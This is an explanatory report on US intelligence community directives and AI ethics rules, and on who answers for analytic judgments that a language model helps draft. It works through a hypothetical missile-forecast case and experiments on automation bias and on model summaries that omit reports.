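# US intelligence analytic standards and AI ethics rules on analyst judgment

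## The documents that govern intelligence analysts' use of AI

The United States Intelligence Community (IC) consists of the federal agencies and offices that the National Security Act of 1947, as amended, defines as its members, which are called IC elements. Some are separate agencies, such as the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), while others, such as the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research, are part of a larger department. The elements collect information from intercepts, satellites, human sources and public records, and many employ analysts to work out what it means.

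Analysts deliver their conclusions in analytic products, which are written or visual assessments such as a paragraph in a daily briefing, an annotated map or a long estimate that several elements write together. The readers, called customers, are policymakers, military commanders and other officials with decisions to make. Customers can seldom check a product against its sources, many of which they will never see, so they depend on analysts to show how good the sources are, how confident they are in their judgments, and which parts are evidence and which are inference. US analysts work under written standards on these points. Since 2020 they have also had guidance on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), and since January 2025 a binding directive on AI.

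The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) heads the IC and issues these rules through the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), usually as Intelligence Community Directives (ICDs). *Intelligence Community Directives*, a public list from the Federation of American Scientists, describes them as the Director's principal means of giving the IC guidance, policy and direction. ICDs are numbered by subject. ICD 203, on analytic standards, and ICD 206, on sourcing, belong to the series on analysis, while ICD 505, on AI, belongs to the series on information management.

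### Why there are common standards

Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, after two intelligence failures. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, agencies held pieces of relevant information but did not put them together. In October 2002, the intelligence community told policymakers that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. Inspectors later found no stockpiles. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in July 2004 that the underlying reporting did not support most of the major judgments, and that analysts had not adequately explained their uncertainty to policymakers.

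The committee found fault with how intelligence was written up as well as how it was collected, and the 2004 law addressed both. It required the DNI to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished analysis is timely, objective, independent of political considerations, based on all available sources and sound in its analytic methods, or tradecraft. Reviewers had to ask whether products properly described their sources and expressed uncertainty, separated intelligence from analysts' assumptions and considered alternatives. These reviews only work if every element of the intelligence community is held to the same standards.

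ODNI issued the first ICD 203 on 21 June 2007. James Clapper, then the Director, signed the present version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), on 2 January 2015. A technical amendment in 2022 strengthened the position of the Analytic Ombuds, an official who hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure. A second, in 2023, required the heads of IC elements to train analysts in the standards every year.

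There are five analytic standards:

- Analysis is objective: analysts know their own assumptions and consider contrary information.
- It is independent of political consideration, and no one shapes it to suit an audience or a policy.
- It is timely enough for customers to act on.
- It draws on all available sources of intelligence.
- It follows the analytic tradecraft standards.

The fifth standard contains nine more, and these do most of the work in practice. In short form, they ask analysts to:

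1. Describe the quality and credibility of the sources, data and methods behind a judgment.
2. Express and explain uncertainty, including how likely an event is and how much confidence the analyst has in the basis for the judgment.
3. Distinguish the underlying intelligence from assumptions and judgments.
4. Analyze alternative explanations and outcomes.
5. Show relevance to the customer and address implications.
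6. Argue clearly and logically, with the main message up front.
7. Explain how a judgment differs from earlier published analysis, or agrees with it.
8. Make accurate judgments, without ducking hard ones for fear of being wrong.
9. Use visual information where it helps.

The directive is binding, since all analytic products "shall be consistent" with these standards. The individual standards, however, mostly use "should". Elements apply them to fit each product's purpose, sources, deadline and customers, so a two-line warning to a commander need not look like a forty-page estimate. Elements also evaluate their products against the same nine standards.

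ICD 203 does not mention AI. Its text dates from 2015, and neither amendment added the subject. A judgment drafted by a model must still meet all nine standards, because they apply to the product, regardless of the tools used to make it. But the directive gives no instructions on how to meet them when AI produced the source summary, the draft or the estimate.

In Section 7510 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 (reproduced in ETO AGORA's archive of AI laws as *FY2024 NDAA, Section 7510*), Congress gave the DNI 120 days from December 2023 to brief it on whether ICD 203, ICD 206 and related directives gave analysts enough direction on using AI tools, providing sourcing information about them and being open with customers about their use. If the Director thought they did, he or she had to explain why. If not, Congress wanted a plan and a timetable for updating them.

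### The AI documents in order

Five sets of documents deal with AI itself, and they differ a good deal in legal force.

| Document | Date | Whom it binds | Standing in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles of AI Ethics for the IC, and AI Ethics Framework for the IC | July 2020 | Nobody directly; a statute and ICD 505 both build on them | In place |
| 50 U.S.C. 3334m | December 2022, amended 2023 and 2025 | The DNI and the heads of IC elements | In force |
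| National Security Memorandum-25 (NSM-25) and its companion framework | 24 October 2024 | Agencies that use AI for national security | NSM-25 rescinded; the framework very probably too |
| ICD 505 | 17 January 2025, later amended | IC elements and their personnel | In force, with references to NSM-25 still in it |
| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) | 5 June 2026 | Agencies with national security functions | In force; main follow-on policy not seen in public |

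ODNI published the two ethics documents, the Principles and the Framework, together. The Principles are six short commitments: respect for the law and integrity, transparency and accountability, objectivity and equity, human-centered development and use, security and resilience, and a grounding in science and technology. The Framework turns these into questions for people who buy, build or use a system, such as what the system is for, who is accountable for it and how they will know when it stops working well. The Framework is advisory, so an analyst who skips one of its questions does not break a rule just by doing so.

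Congress then indirectly gave the advice some legal weight. Under 50 U.S.C. 3334m, enacted in December 2022, the DNI must establish policies on how the IC acquires, develops and uses AI, and must keep them consistent with the 2020 ethics documents "or any successor guidance". That clause appears in the official print, the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, and in a later unofficial copy, PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, which includes the December 2025 amendments.

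The amendments left the clause unchanged but added detail around it. In December 2023 Congress gave the Director one year to produce minimum policies, including a common vocabulary, guidelines for evaluating models and documentation requirements for tools from outside suppliers. In December 2025 Congress added testing standards that scale with risk and extended the policies, as far as possible, to publicly available models that the IC hosts in classified environments. All of these duties fall on the Director, the IC's chief AI officer and the heads of elements, not on individual analysts.

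President Biden issued NSM-25, a memorandum on AI in national security, on 24 October 2024 with a companion document, the Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security. The framework contained the operative rules, which restricted certain uses of AI and set minimum practices for managing the risks of others. Both documents bound agencies by presidential direction, so a later president could withdraw them unilaterally.

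Avril Haines, Biden's DNI, signed ICD 505 on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration and about four weeks after the statutory deadline. The current text, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives the IC and each of its elements a chief AI officer. Elements must approve each proposed use of AI, audit their AI periodically, and register their models once the IC has a designated registry. IC personnel remain responsible for analysis that draws on AI, and recipients are entitled, with exceptions, to know when AI produced or substantially influenced what they receive.

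ICD 505 mostly defers to the older rules on analysis itself. It leaves analytic bias to ICD 203, and it requires elements, "when relevant", to design and deploy AI so that personnel can adhere to ICD 203 and ICD 206. The people who write the product are still responsible for meeting those standards.

Apart from its clause on risk management, ICD 505, the AI directive, does not cover AI that is available free to the public on public terms, has not been modified by any IC element and is used lawfully. An analyst who runs foreign newspaper articles through a free chatbot is therefore largely outside the directive, but ICD 203 applies in full once the result goes into an analytic product.

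ODNI later amended ICD 505, *Artificial Intelligence*, which Haines had signed, to reflect President Trump's orders of 20 January 2025 on diversity programs. The amended version drops the role of the IC's diversity chief but keeps the original clauses on ethics, risk and personnel.

### What NSPM-11 did to the earlier guidance

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, commits the national security agencies to adopting commercial AI faster, from several suppliers and with testing, and holds agency heads accountable for lawful use. Within days, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, accused the administration in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

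Section 3(f), the important line for analysts, rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance", but Trump did not list that guidance. The phrase must refer mainly to the companion framework of October 2024, which came out on the same day as NSM-25 and served only to accompany it. It is less clear whether the phrase also covers ICD 505.

ICD 505 probably remains in force even though NSM-25 does not. In its opening policy section, ODNI states that the directive advances the goals and direction of NSM-25 and the framework, which could suggest that it was associated guidance and ended with the memorandum. That argument is weak for three reasons. First, ICD 505 cites other authorities rather than NSM-25, namely the National Security Act, section 6702 of the intelligence authorization act for fiscal 2023 (the source of 3334m) and Executive Order 12333, the standing order on intelligence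 activities. Second, section 7(a) of NSPM-11 preserves any authority that the law gives to an agency or its head, which includes the DNI's authority to make AI policy. Third, section 3(e) of the same memorandum tells the heads of IC elements to update their existing policies, which would be an odd instruction if the central policy had just ended.

So ICD 505 very probably stands. Parts of it now refer to something that does not, and the effect varies from clause to clause.

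The purpose stated in section D.1.b, advancing the goals of NSM-25, has no further use. Section D.3.e requires elements to perform impact assessments and refers them to NSM-25, the framework, and guidance from ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer. Elements can still follow that guidance, but no longer the other two.

The withdrawal of the 2024 rules affects ICD 505 through section D.5.b. That section requires the IC's chief AI officer to establish an IC-wide risk management framework that incorporates, at a minimum, the use restrictions and minimum practices "established in" NSM-25 and its companion. Lawyers could read this in two ways. On one reading, ODNI adopted the content of the 2024 rules as its own in January 2025, and that content remains in force until ODNI changes it. On the other, the clause only refers to the two documents, whose text has now been withdrawn. The first reading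 is easier to defend if the chief AI officer had already issued an IC framework before June 2026, because that framework would rest on ICD 505 and not on NSM-25. Under either reading, the officer may add restrictions and minimum practices after consulting the council of element AI officers, so ODNI could keep any of the old rules that it wanted and that fit the new policy. D.5.b is also the only clause that covers free public tools, so if it no longer has any content, ICD 505 has no rules for them.

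There is a precedent for leaving an outdated reference in a directive. ICD 505 mentions the chief AI officers required by Executive Order 14110, Biden's general order on AI, which Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. ODNI's later amendment cites the revoking order but leaves the mention of Executive Order 14110 in place. Nobody seems to have concluded that the directive had lapsed.

The clauses that matter most to an analyst's judgment cover personnel, notification and the link to ICD 203 and 206. They do not mention NSM-25, and their wording is the same as it was before June 2026.

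The 2020 ethics documents also survive, more securely than anything else on the list except the statute. They are four years older than NSM-25, so they can hardly count as guidance associated with it. The statute names them, and so does ICD 505. Section D.3.d of ICD 505 makes adherence to IC guidance on AI ethics "or successor documents" part of the minimum safeguard that elements must apply to protect civil liberties and privacy. This makes an advisory text mandatory for that purpose. The requirement is strong when an analyst's model handles information about Americans. It is much weaker when the question is whether a foreign army is about to move, because D.3.d does not address the quality of judgments.

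The statute also leaves the Director room to change the rules. It requires the Director to have AI policies and keep them consistent with the ethics documents or their successors, but the Director can write the successors. Section 3334m does not require ODNI to keep ICD 505 in particular, or its clauses on personnel and notification. Congress may also change the statute again. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), as the committee reported it on 20 May, contains a section 703 on improving the IC's AI policies, standards and guidance.

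### What has changed since, and what has not

Section 3(c) of NSPM-11 gave the budget director and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets rules for classified and other sensitive government systems, 90 days to issue a policy on the governance of AI in those systems. The policy was due on 3 September 2026, but no sign of it had appeared in public by early October. It may have been issued anyway, since the memorandum does not require the committee to publish it, and a classified annex was due on the same date. The policy that re-established the same committee, which Edwards (2026) reported on in June in *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*, is easy to mistake for this one but concerns cybersecurity.

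The new guidance has not come out, and the duty to update in section 3(e) begins only after it does. Until then, element heads are not late in revising anything, and analysts continue to work under the existing directives.

Those directives appear to be unchanged. The Federation of American Scientists' list, as of July 2026, gives January 2015 as the date for ICD 203 and ICD 206, and January 2025 for ICD 505. The only entry on sourcing newer than ICD 206 is a December 2024 standard on citing public, commercial and open-source information. The list omits known amendments to ICD 203 and ICD 505, so it could be missing another small one. A full reissue of any of the three by July would be harder to overlook.

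On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that directs executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order exempts statutes and does not require agencies to alter documents already issued (Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*). MeriTalk reported that the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, and that the president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to enact. The order therefore does not change what analysts must do.

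The renaming has already made the documents harder to find. The IC's public website now lists the 2020 texts as ethics documents for "Super Intelligence", which the order did not require. The same list still includes the companion framework of October 2024, also under its new name. Someone at ODNI may regard the framework as still in force, but more likely the editors replaced the term throughout without checking which entries the President had withdrawn. Listing a rescinded document does not restore it, but an analyst who consults the page cannot tell from it that the framework's standing is in doubt.

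Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said at an event in April 2026 that the agency plans to put AI "coworkers" into its analytic platforms. According to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026), he added that they would help analysts draft and edit judgments but would not do the thinking.

Suppose an analyst covers State A, whose army has been active near a disputed border. She has 400 new reports and a day to write, so she asks a model on her element's classified network to summarize them and draft the main judgment. The draft's main judgment is that State A will move missiles to the border within 30 days. She reads some of the reports, edits the draft and sends it up for approval. If approved, it will go to a customer who must decide whether to respond.

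## Who answers for a judgment that a machine helped to make

Before the draft on State A reaches a customer, several people will have handled it, in different ways. Four notions are easy to run together here:

- Writing a judgment means choosing its content and its words. The model wrote the first version of the missile judgment, and the analyst edited it.
- Approving it means deciding that it can go to the customer. A reviewer, often the analyst's manager, does this.
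- Being responsible for it means having a duty to answer for it, and bearing the consequences if it was badly made.
- Overseeing the tool means choosing the model, testing it and dealing with complaints about it. An analyst usually has no part in this.

When analysts wrote their own drafts, the writer was the obvious person to answer for the text, and there was little reason to separate writing from responsibility. In April 2026, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), the CIA used AI to produce a report with no human involvement in the writing. If responsibility depended only on who wrote the text, nobody would answer for that report.

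A judgment can also be wrong without being badly made. Suppose the product calls the missile move "likely", which in ICD 203 means a probability of 55 to 80 percent, and the missiles stay where they are. Events judged likely will fail to happen 20 to 45 percent of the time, even if analysts do everything right. ICD 203 calls for the most accurate judgments possible given the available information and its known gaps. So an analyst who answers for a judgment has to be able to explain how she reached it and what she checked, but she does not have to have been right.

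### What each document assigns

In ICD 203, ODNI makes analysts personally responsible for objectivity and requires the heads of IC elements to ensure that the products they send out properly apply the standards. The directive does not mention the reviewers who approve products between these two levels. Their duties come from each element's internal procedures.

Under ICD 203, a product should explain "the analyst's confidence" in the basis for a judgment, and the message the customer receives should be the one "the analyst intended to send". Both phrases tie the judgment to what an individual analyst thinks. An analyst can satisfy both with a sentence that a model drafted, but only if she first works out what she believes and then compares the sentence with it. If she keeps the sentence because it reads well, she has not formed the confidence reported as hers.

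The principle on human-centered use in the 2020 *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* commits the U.S. Intelligence Community to tempering technological guidance with human judgment, "especially when" an action could deprive people of constitutional rights or interfere with their civil liberties. The word "especially" emphasizes those cases, but the commitment also applies to all others, including a judgment about foreign missiles.

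The general commitment to "tempering" a model's output with human judgment does not settle whose judgment counts, and "tempering" could mean anything from a full check to a quick edit. Another principle commits the IC to develop mechanisms "to identify responsibilities", which leaves those responsibilities to be identified later. The Principles also leave existing laws and policies unchanged, so nobody can cite the Principles to shift a duty that ICD 203 places on an analyst.

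The *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020) includes more detailed questions. Who should be the accountable human, and do they know they are accountable? How does accountability pass to another human? What does this person need to know about the AI to judge its reliability? Should a human step in before analysts use the results, or only before the results go further? An element of the Intelligence Community that wrote down its answers for a summarizing tool would settle much of what the directives leave open.

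An element is not required to do that for the missile judgment, since the guide is "not a checklist" and the risk assessment determines how far a human is involved. The accountable human in these questions answers for the AI rather than for a product, so a program manager could fill the role without ever seeing the draft on State A.

Under the main rule, section D.6.a of ODNI's ICD 505, IC personnel "shall remain responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions, and outcomes" that come from insights gleaned using AI. The word "remain" suggests that the clause preserves whatever duties a person already had and creates no new ones, so the analyst still answers for her judgment and the reviewer for his approval. "IC personnel" covers both of them, as well as the chief AI officer and the head of the element.

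The word "outcomes" makes more sense when read together with ICD 203 than when read literally. Under ICD 203, analysts are judged by what they did with the information they had. Read literally, "outcomes" would make an analyst answer for whether State A moves its missiles and what the customer does about it, neither of which she controls. Nothing in ICD 505 suggests that ODNI meant to replace the ICD 203 test with a stricter one for people who use AI.

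Section D.6.b(2) adds that IC personnel "shall be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace" what a model finds or recommends, "when appropriate". An analyst must be able to do these things, but the section does not order her to review anything. Presumably the element, which approves and deploys the AI, must ensure that she can. "Able" could mean that she has permission, or that she has the time, access and skill. "When appropriate" could mean that she may reject any finding she thinks unsound, or that her element decides when she may. The first reading fits D.6.a better, because it makes little sense to hold someone accountable for a finding that she was not allowed to reject.

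Under a neighboring clause, D.6.b(1), individuals do have a duty to understand the appropriate use of each AI instance they work with, and they are accountable for keeping to it.

ICD 505 deals with the tool separately. Each element's chief AI officer oversees its AI from start to finish, and section D.4.b requires the element to have "processes for identifying accountability" for unexpected, inaccurate or unintentionally biased outputs. These processes would be unnecessary if D.6.a already made the user answer for every bad output, so ODNI seems to have expected accountability to vary from case to case.

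NSPM-11 names more senior people, but for a different purpose. Section 2(d) makes commanders, directors and heads of agencies accountable for ensuring that "these obligations" are met. The phrase refers to the preceding requirements to avoid censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and to respect civil liberties and privacy. They do not include accuracy. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), has the same scope. The clause could apply to analysis if a model gave its drafts an ideological slant, but not if the model overlooked important reports.

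The memorandum also bases accountability on the chain of command, which fits analysis awkwardly. A superior can order an analyst to write about State A by tomorrow, but ICD 203 does not allow the superior to distort her conclusion to suit a policy.

### The argument for holding the analyst responsible

The usual view, that the analyst answers for what she submits, can be put as an argument from these texts:

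1. Someone must answer for each analytic product.
2. A person can fairly answer only for what they could examine and change.
3. Section D.6.b(2) gives IC personnel the power to examine and change what a model produces.
4. So the analyst answers for the product, whatever the model contributed.

Even if the three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. The power in D.6.b(2) belongs to the reviewer as much as to the analyst, so the premises don't single her out. ICD 203 can fill the gap, since the product expresses her confidence and her intended message, and she puts the judgment forward as her own. With that addition, the argument shows that she answers for the product, but not that she alone does.

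The 2004 law supports the claim that someone must answer for a judgment, since it required the DNI to put someone in charge of analytic standards. But *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, in the U.S. Code, allows this to be an "individual or entity", so an office can fill the role, and its task is to oversee products in general. The statute does not require a named person to answer for every paragraph. For the CIA's machine-written report, the natural candidates to answer are whoever ordered it and whoever decided what to do with it.

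The claim that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they control is less secure, because existing rules already depart from it. Under ICD 203, the head of a large element answers for thousands of products that he or she has never read. Few people find this unfair, which suggests that the claim confuses the duty to answer for something with blame. A person can have a duty to explain a mistake, correct it and fix its cause without having controlled it, but it is unfair to reprimand someone for a mistake they had no real chance to catch. The claim is therefore plausible for blame but too strict for the duty to answer, and the objections to holding the analyst responsible are mostly objections to blaming her.

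One of those objections, that nobody can fully inspect how a model arrived at its draft, is true but weaker than it appears. Analysts have always relied on things whose workings they could not inspect, such as a human source's memory. They judge a source by its access, its track record and other evidence, and they can judge the draft in the same way. If the reports support the claim that missiles will move, it does not matter much how the model arrived at it.

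Omissions are harder to deal with, because the power to reject a finding is of little use when the model leaves one out. The analyst can check a sentence in the draft against the reports it relies on, but she cannot check the draft against reports the model passed over unless she finds them herself. Reading all 400 reports at three minutes each would take 20 hours, and she has a day. A writer in Small Wars Journal (2026) uses the term "epistemic delegation" for a similar problem in military operations, where commercial platforms help to determine which data appear on a commander's screen and which threats look urgent. The platform has then narrowed what the commander considers before the commander makes a judgment. Analysts face the same narrowing with tools such as the CIA's OSIRIS, which condenses large volumes of open-source material into summaries, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI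 Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*.

Another objection is that D.6.b(2) may not give analysts real power, because an analyst may have little choice about using the model and too little time to check it. The pressure to adopt AI is strong. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, said that the agency "simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). NSPM-11 calls for making frontier models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". Semafor reported that Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, expects the planned AI coworkers to be in place within two years.

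None of this requires an individual analyst to use a model. But a manager who knows that the model can get through 400 reports in minutes may set a deadline that nobody could meet without it. The analyst would still have the right to reject the model's draft, but not enough time to write her own.

How serious this is depends on what "able" means in D.6.b(2). If it means only that she has permission, the element meets its duty if the software lets her delete the draft. If it means that she can do so in practice, an element that leaves no time for review breaks the directive and can hardly blame her for what she missed. The second reading is better, because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias), and permission alone does nothing about that. An analyst who thinks a deadline makes sound work impossible can also raise the problem inside her element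 and, if that fails, with the ombuds.

Blame may also fall on the person with the least control. The analyst did not choose the model, test it or decide how many reports she would have to cover, but an inquiry will look at her work first. Under D.6.a of the directive, she answers for "outcomes", while the duties of the officials above her are mostly to establish processes. An official can meet such a duty by having a process, even when the outputs are bad.

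### Answering for work that someone else did

A common reply is that responsibility goes with a role. A manager answers for a staff member's report without having written it or being able to see into the writer's mind. On this view, an analyst who uses a model would be in the same position. The CIA seems to be moving toward this arrangement. According to *CIA Moves to Embed AI Across Intelligence Workflows*, Ellis has spoken of plans for officers to oversee networks of AI agents, in effect managing digital teams.

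The comparison works for the duty to answer. It works less well for blame, for several reasons:

- Managers usually have some say in who works for them, while analysts get the model that their element has approved.
- A manager learns over time what kinds of mistakes a staff member makes. One of the questions in the 2020 Framework is whether developers have explained that machine errors may differ from human errors, so experience with junior colleagues may be a poor guide. A new version of the model may also behave differently from the last one.
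- A staff member who leaves out eight reports can explain why, and can also bear part of the blame. A model cannot bear any. If the analyst takes on the whole of the share that a human assistant would have carried, she ends up with more blame than a manager would for the same mistake.

The missing share of responsibility should go to the people who chose the model and decided how analysts would use it, because they had the kind of control that a manager has over staff and the analyst did not.

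In *AI and Expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name William Martin writes that intelligence is fundamentally a delegation by decision makers "of their senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, and a military planner cannot inspect an enemy's missiles, so both hand the work to people who can collect and interpret the information.

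If that is right, the analyst in the State A case is already acting for the customer when she opens the model, and she passes part of the task on. The customer did not choose the model and may not know about it. Someone who passes on a task that another person entrusted to them normally still owes that person the result, just as a building contractor who brings in an electrician still answers to the homeowner for the wiring. This is a good reason to hold people responsible, but a weaker reason to hold the analyst personally responsible. On Martin's definition, the customer delegates to a service, so the service is answerable, though the analyst knows more about this particular judgment than anyone else there.

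Computer scientists sometimes use the word "delegation" differently. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose a framework in which AI agents delegate tasks to other agents and to humans, and in which delegating a task includes transferring authority, responsibility and accountability for it. Section D.6.a rules this out for analysis, because IC personnel remain responsible even when a model does the work. The 2020 Framework is consistent with this, since its question about transferring accountability only concerns a transfer "to another human".

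### Tracing an error in the State A case

Suppose the product goes out with the judgment that State A will "very likely" move missiles to the border within 30 days. The missiles do not move. A later review finds that eight of the 400 reports described the launchers going back to a depot for repairs. The model's summary left out those eight, and the draft relied on older reports.

The review would begin with the analyst. Under D.6.b(1) she had to know what her element had approved the model for. If it was approved to summarize reports and she also had it draft judgments, that part is her fault whatever else went wrong. If the element had approved both uses, the review should consider what she could have done in a day. ICD 203 required her to consider contrary information, so she should have searched the 400 reports for signs that the launchers were not ready. A few searches would have taken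 minutes and could well have turned up the depot. If she read only the reports the draft cited, she did not look for contrary evidence and deserves some blame. If she searched sensibly and the eight reports used terms nobody would have guessed, she still has to explain and correct the judgment, but she did not make it badly. In either case she could have told the reviewer that she had read only some of the reports.

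The reviewer is also one of the "IC personnel" in D.6.a, and approving the product was his decision. How much he could fairly be expected to catch depends on what he was given. According to The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, the alternatives an analyst considered and the source biases she weighed do not usually accompany the finished document. AI can make this worse. Daniel Suitor of Legion Intelligence points out in ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle* (2026) that an analyst who pastes material into an AI system knows what she left out, while the reviewer does not. He wants each product to carry a record of what the AI proposed and what the analyst accepted or rejected. His employer designs AI systems for intelligence agencies, so he has a commercial interest in the question, but such a record would be useful in this case.

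It would not have revealed the depot reports, though. The model dropped them, so neither the analyst nor the reviewer knew they were missing. The reviewer could still have asked how many of the 400 reports she had read and whether she had looked for evidence against the judgment. If he knew a model had written the draft and did not ask, he shares the blame. If nobody told him, his share is smaller.

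The element's chief AI officer is also responsible if the omission was part of a pattern. ICD 505 requires elements to approve AI for particular uses, test it for unexpected changes in performance, and respond to user feedback. The element may have tested the model on batches of 20 reports and then approved it for batches of any size, or other analysts may have already complained that it favored whatever most of the reports agreed on. In either case, the mistake was made before the State A analyst opened the tool. The officer would answer for letting analysts rely on the model for work it did badly, not for the missile judgment itself.

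The head of the element ranks above the officer and is the only person with explicit duties for both analysis and AI. ICD 203 makes the head responsible for ensuring that products apply the standards, and ICD 505 requires the head to set up the processes for approving, testing and correcting AI. If an inquiry finds that the analyst was careful and the model was properly tested, but the deadline left no time for the analyst to check the model's output, it should hold responsible the head or whoever set deadlines on the head's behalf.

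The vendor is outside D.6.a, since its staff are not IC personnel in the ordinary sense, and its duties come mainly from its contract. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicts that the principles of NSPM-11, which include reliability, will probably become contract requirements. A single bad summary would be unlikely to breach those requirements. NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but a model's tendency to drop minority reports looks more like a defect than a pattern of conduct by the company. The vendor's position is worse if it knew about the tendency and did not tell the government.

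NSPM-11 also weakens the case against vendors. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If the vendor offers a fix and the element does not install it, the element answers for the next omission.

The discussion so far covers a model on the element's own network. If the analyst had used a free public chatbot, which ICD 505 mostly does not cover, D.6 would not have applied either, and there would probably have been no contract with the vendor. The analyst and the reviewer would then have to answer most of the review's questions.

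## Independent judgment when a model supplies the draft

An analyst could check and correct every sentence of the State A draft, and take responsibility for it, but never ask what she would have concluded without it. ICD 203 expects her to ask, since its objectivity standard says analysts must know their own assumptions and use "practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias". They should also be alert to the influence of "existing analytic positions or judgments".

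When ODNI issued that text in 2015, an existing position usually meant something the office had already published or a senior colleague's view. A model's draft also fits that description, and it reaches the analyst before she has formed her own view.

Under tradecraft standard 4, products should identify and assess "plausible alternative hypotheses", discuss matters such as their assumptions and likelihood, and name signs that would make each more or less likely. This matters most when analysts are forecasting or face a lot of uncertainty, and the missile judgment involves both.

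A model's draft can make these standards harder to meet. The analyst may stay close to the model's answer because she saw it first. She may never see the reports the draft left out. The draft's alternatives may look varied but all rest on a single assumption.

### Staying close to the first answer

Psychologists call this anchoring, and intelligence services had trouble abandoning a first account long before they had language models. In *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023), IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, describes the source code-named Curveball, who supplied virtually all the reporting on Iraq's alleged mobile biological weapons facilities and had made it up. IARPA notes that people discounted or ignored the evidence against him.

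*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on whether military personnel follow a machine's wrong answer. It compares 236 US Army cadets at West Point, tested in May 2025, with 702 people of similar age and education in nine countries who took the same test in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by its wings and tail. After answering, they saw advice attributed to an AI system or a human analyst, some of it wrong, and could then change their answer.

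In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, wrong AI advice changed few answers. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent, but these figures understate the effect of wrong advice because they include many trials in which the AI was right. Among trials with wrong advice, and after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, the estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

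The cadets also switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent of cases) than when they described testing as still under way (4.6 percent). It made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. An element that tells analysts what its tests of a model found would give them information they could act on.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure does not show how often people refused help they needed. Judging by the number of trials, it appears to include every easier round with AI advice, even those where the participant had already chosen correctly and had no reason to switch.

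It is uncertain how much of this applies to analysts, because cadets are students and a silhouette is easier to check than a forecast. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent where experts worked on tasks from their own jobs. That is encouraging for analysts, who care about their subject and have a reputation to protect.

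Other findings are less encouraging. Most of the studies that found the bias asked people to make predictions, which is harder than classifying something in front of them, and the missile judgment is a prediction. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people make more of these errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varies. If so, analysts will get worse at catching models' mistakes as those mistakes become rarer.

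### What the summary leaves out

The West Point experiment could measure only what people did with advice they had received, not what they missed because a machine had not mentioned it.

*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment closer to real intelligence work. Soldiers in an intelligence master's program in Munich received 50 news articles about the poison gas attack at Khan Shaykhun, Syria, in April 2017. The United States and several allies said the Syrian air force had dropped sarin, while Syria, Russia and Iran said conventional bombs had hit an insurgent gas store. Only about a third of the articles bore directly on the attack.

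The researchers randomly gave 14 soldiers a tool with AI search, automatic summaries and tagging of names and places. The other 15 had an ordinary keyword search. Both groups had 25 minutes to answer questions and five more to rate how likely various statements were. Seven experienced military analysts, working without a time limit, set the standard for a good answer. They took 3 hours and 49 minutes on average.

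The soldiers with AI scored more than six and a half points higher overall, and their probability ratings were closer to the experts'. This is good evidence that a model helps someone with too much to read and too little time. The gains came on questions with short, factual answers. On tasks that required an argument from ambiguous material, the groups did not differ significantly, though with so few participants the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference. One author works for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company.

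The test also included two trick questions, and the AI search got both wrong. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the gas attack. None had, but Nitzl and colleagues explain that the model always finds a passage that could answer the question. An analyst who asks when State A will move its missiles may therefore get a date from reports that contain no sign of a move. She would do better to ask what information the reports contain about the launchers.

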